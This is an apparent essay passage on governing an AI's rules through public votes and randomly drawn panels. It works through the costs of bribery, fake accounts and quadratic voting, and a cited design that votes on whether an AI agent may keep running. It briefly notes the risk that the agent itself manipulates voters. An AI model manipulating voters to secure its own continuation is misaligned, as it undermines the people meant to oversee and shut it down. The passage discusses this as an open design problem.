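A small panel is also easier to pressure once outsiders know who is on it. If 1,000 members are split 530 to 470, a briber can reverse the result by buying 31 votes. At $1,000 each, that costs $31,000, far less than bribing a large part of the public. An organiser can keep members' names secret until the end and use secret ballots, so that a briber can't check how they voted. Members who meet in person can't secretly send someone else or let an AI agent answer for them, though they could still repeat arguments that a chatbot gave them.

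The organiser could rig the draw. To rule this out, it could publish a digital fingerprint of the numbered register and then select people by a formula that uses the result of a later public lottery. An independent auditor could check that the names matched without revealing them to anyone else.

### Voting inside the panel

Quadratic voting could still be useful in such a panel. Members could show which of the 25 clauses matter most to them, and nobody could gain credits by opening more accounts. Staff could also coach members until they could use their credits as they intended, which is hard to do with the general public.

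However, quadratic voting makes bribery cheaper. In the panel split 530 to 470, suppose each member casts 2 votes on the clause, so the majority leads by 120 votes. A bribed member who switches sides and puts all 100 credits on the clause takes 2 votes from the majority and gives 10 to the minority, a swing of 12. Bribing 11 such members would reverse the result, compared with 31 under one person, one vote. Members who spend several days together can also easily agree to trade votes across clauses. An organiser could avoid both problems by using quadratic voting only to decide which clauses deserve the most discussion, then giving each member one vote on the final wording.

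Delegation has less to offer on a randomly chosen panel, because members are paid to study the questions and can consult experts without giving them their votes. If half the members delegated to the three most confident speakers, the panel would lose much of the representativeness it gained from the random draw. People delegated too often in experiments by Mooers and colleagues, which suggests that panel members would also misjudge when to delegate.

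### Combining an open vote with a verified one

Some designs keep the open vote, because it lets everyone take part, and add a safeguard. Bennett and colleagues suggest an identity quorum for DAOs, under which a proposal must win the quadratic vote and also receive a "yes" from a minimum number of verified people. The quorum stops an attacker from passing a proposal that hardly any real person wants, but it does little when opinion is divided. If 10,000 verified people vote and 45% of them support a clause, its 4,500 supporters easily meet a quorum of 500. Fake accounts in the open vote can then add the votes the clause still needs to win.

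*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) combines a quadratic formula with a minimum level of support to decide whether a deployed AI agent may keep running. People contribute credits for or against the agent, and the system scores each side by adding the square roots of the contributions and squaring the total, the formula Gitcoin uses for donations. The agent gets computing time only if its support reaches the minimum and exceeds the opposition by a set margin.

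In their example, five supporters contribute 4 credits each and a single opponent contributes 36. Support is (5 × 2)² = 100 and opposition is 36, so the agent may run. But the model assumes that every participant is a verified, distinct person. If the opponent splits the 36 credits evenly across four accounts, opposition becomes (4 × 3)² = 144 and the agent stops. The minimum also doesn't guarantee broad support, since one person contributing 100 credits produces the same score as the five supporters.

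Chandra and colleagues consider their design a poor fit for general-purpose chatbots, which have no clearly defined community of affected people. They think it would work better for, say, an agent that allocates a city's resources. The main unsolved problem they identify is that the AI agent itself could manipulate voters, and proof of personhood wouldn't prevent that.

A stronger safeguard would require a majority in both the open vote and a panel drawn by lot. In the examples above, forcing through a change would then cost about $9,000 for credentials and $31,000 for bribes. But someone who wanted to block a popular change would need to defeat it in only one vote, and would choose the cheaper one. The rule would therefore protect the existing text, which the developer wrote, far better than the public's wishes.

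Using the two votes for different purposes avoids this imbalance. Voters in the open vote could choose ten clauses for the panel to consider, and the panel could decide what to do about them. Fake accounts might then waste some of the panel's time or keep a clause off the list, but they couldn't decide how any clause was worded. Letting the panel add a few clauses of its own would also make it harder for an attacker to keep a subject off the agenda. Most people would have a say only in what the panel discussed, and the organiser would have to tell them so before they voted.
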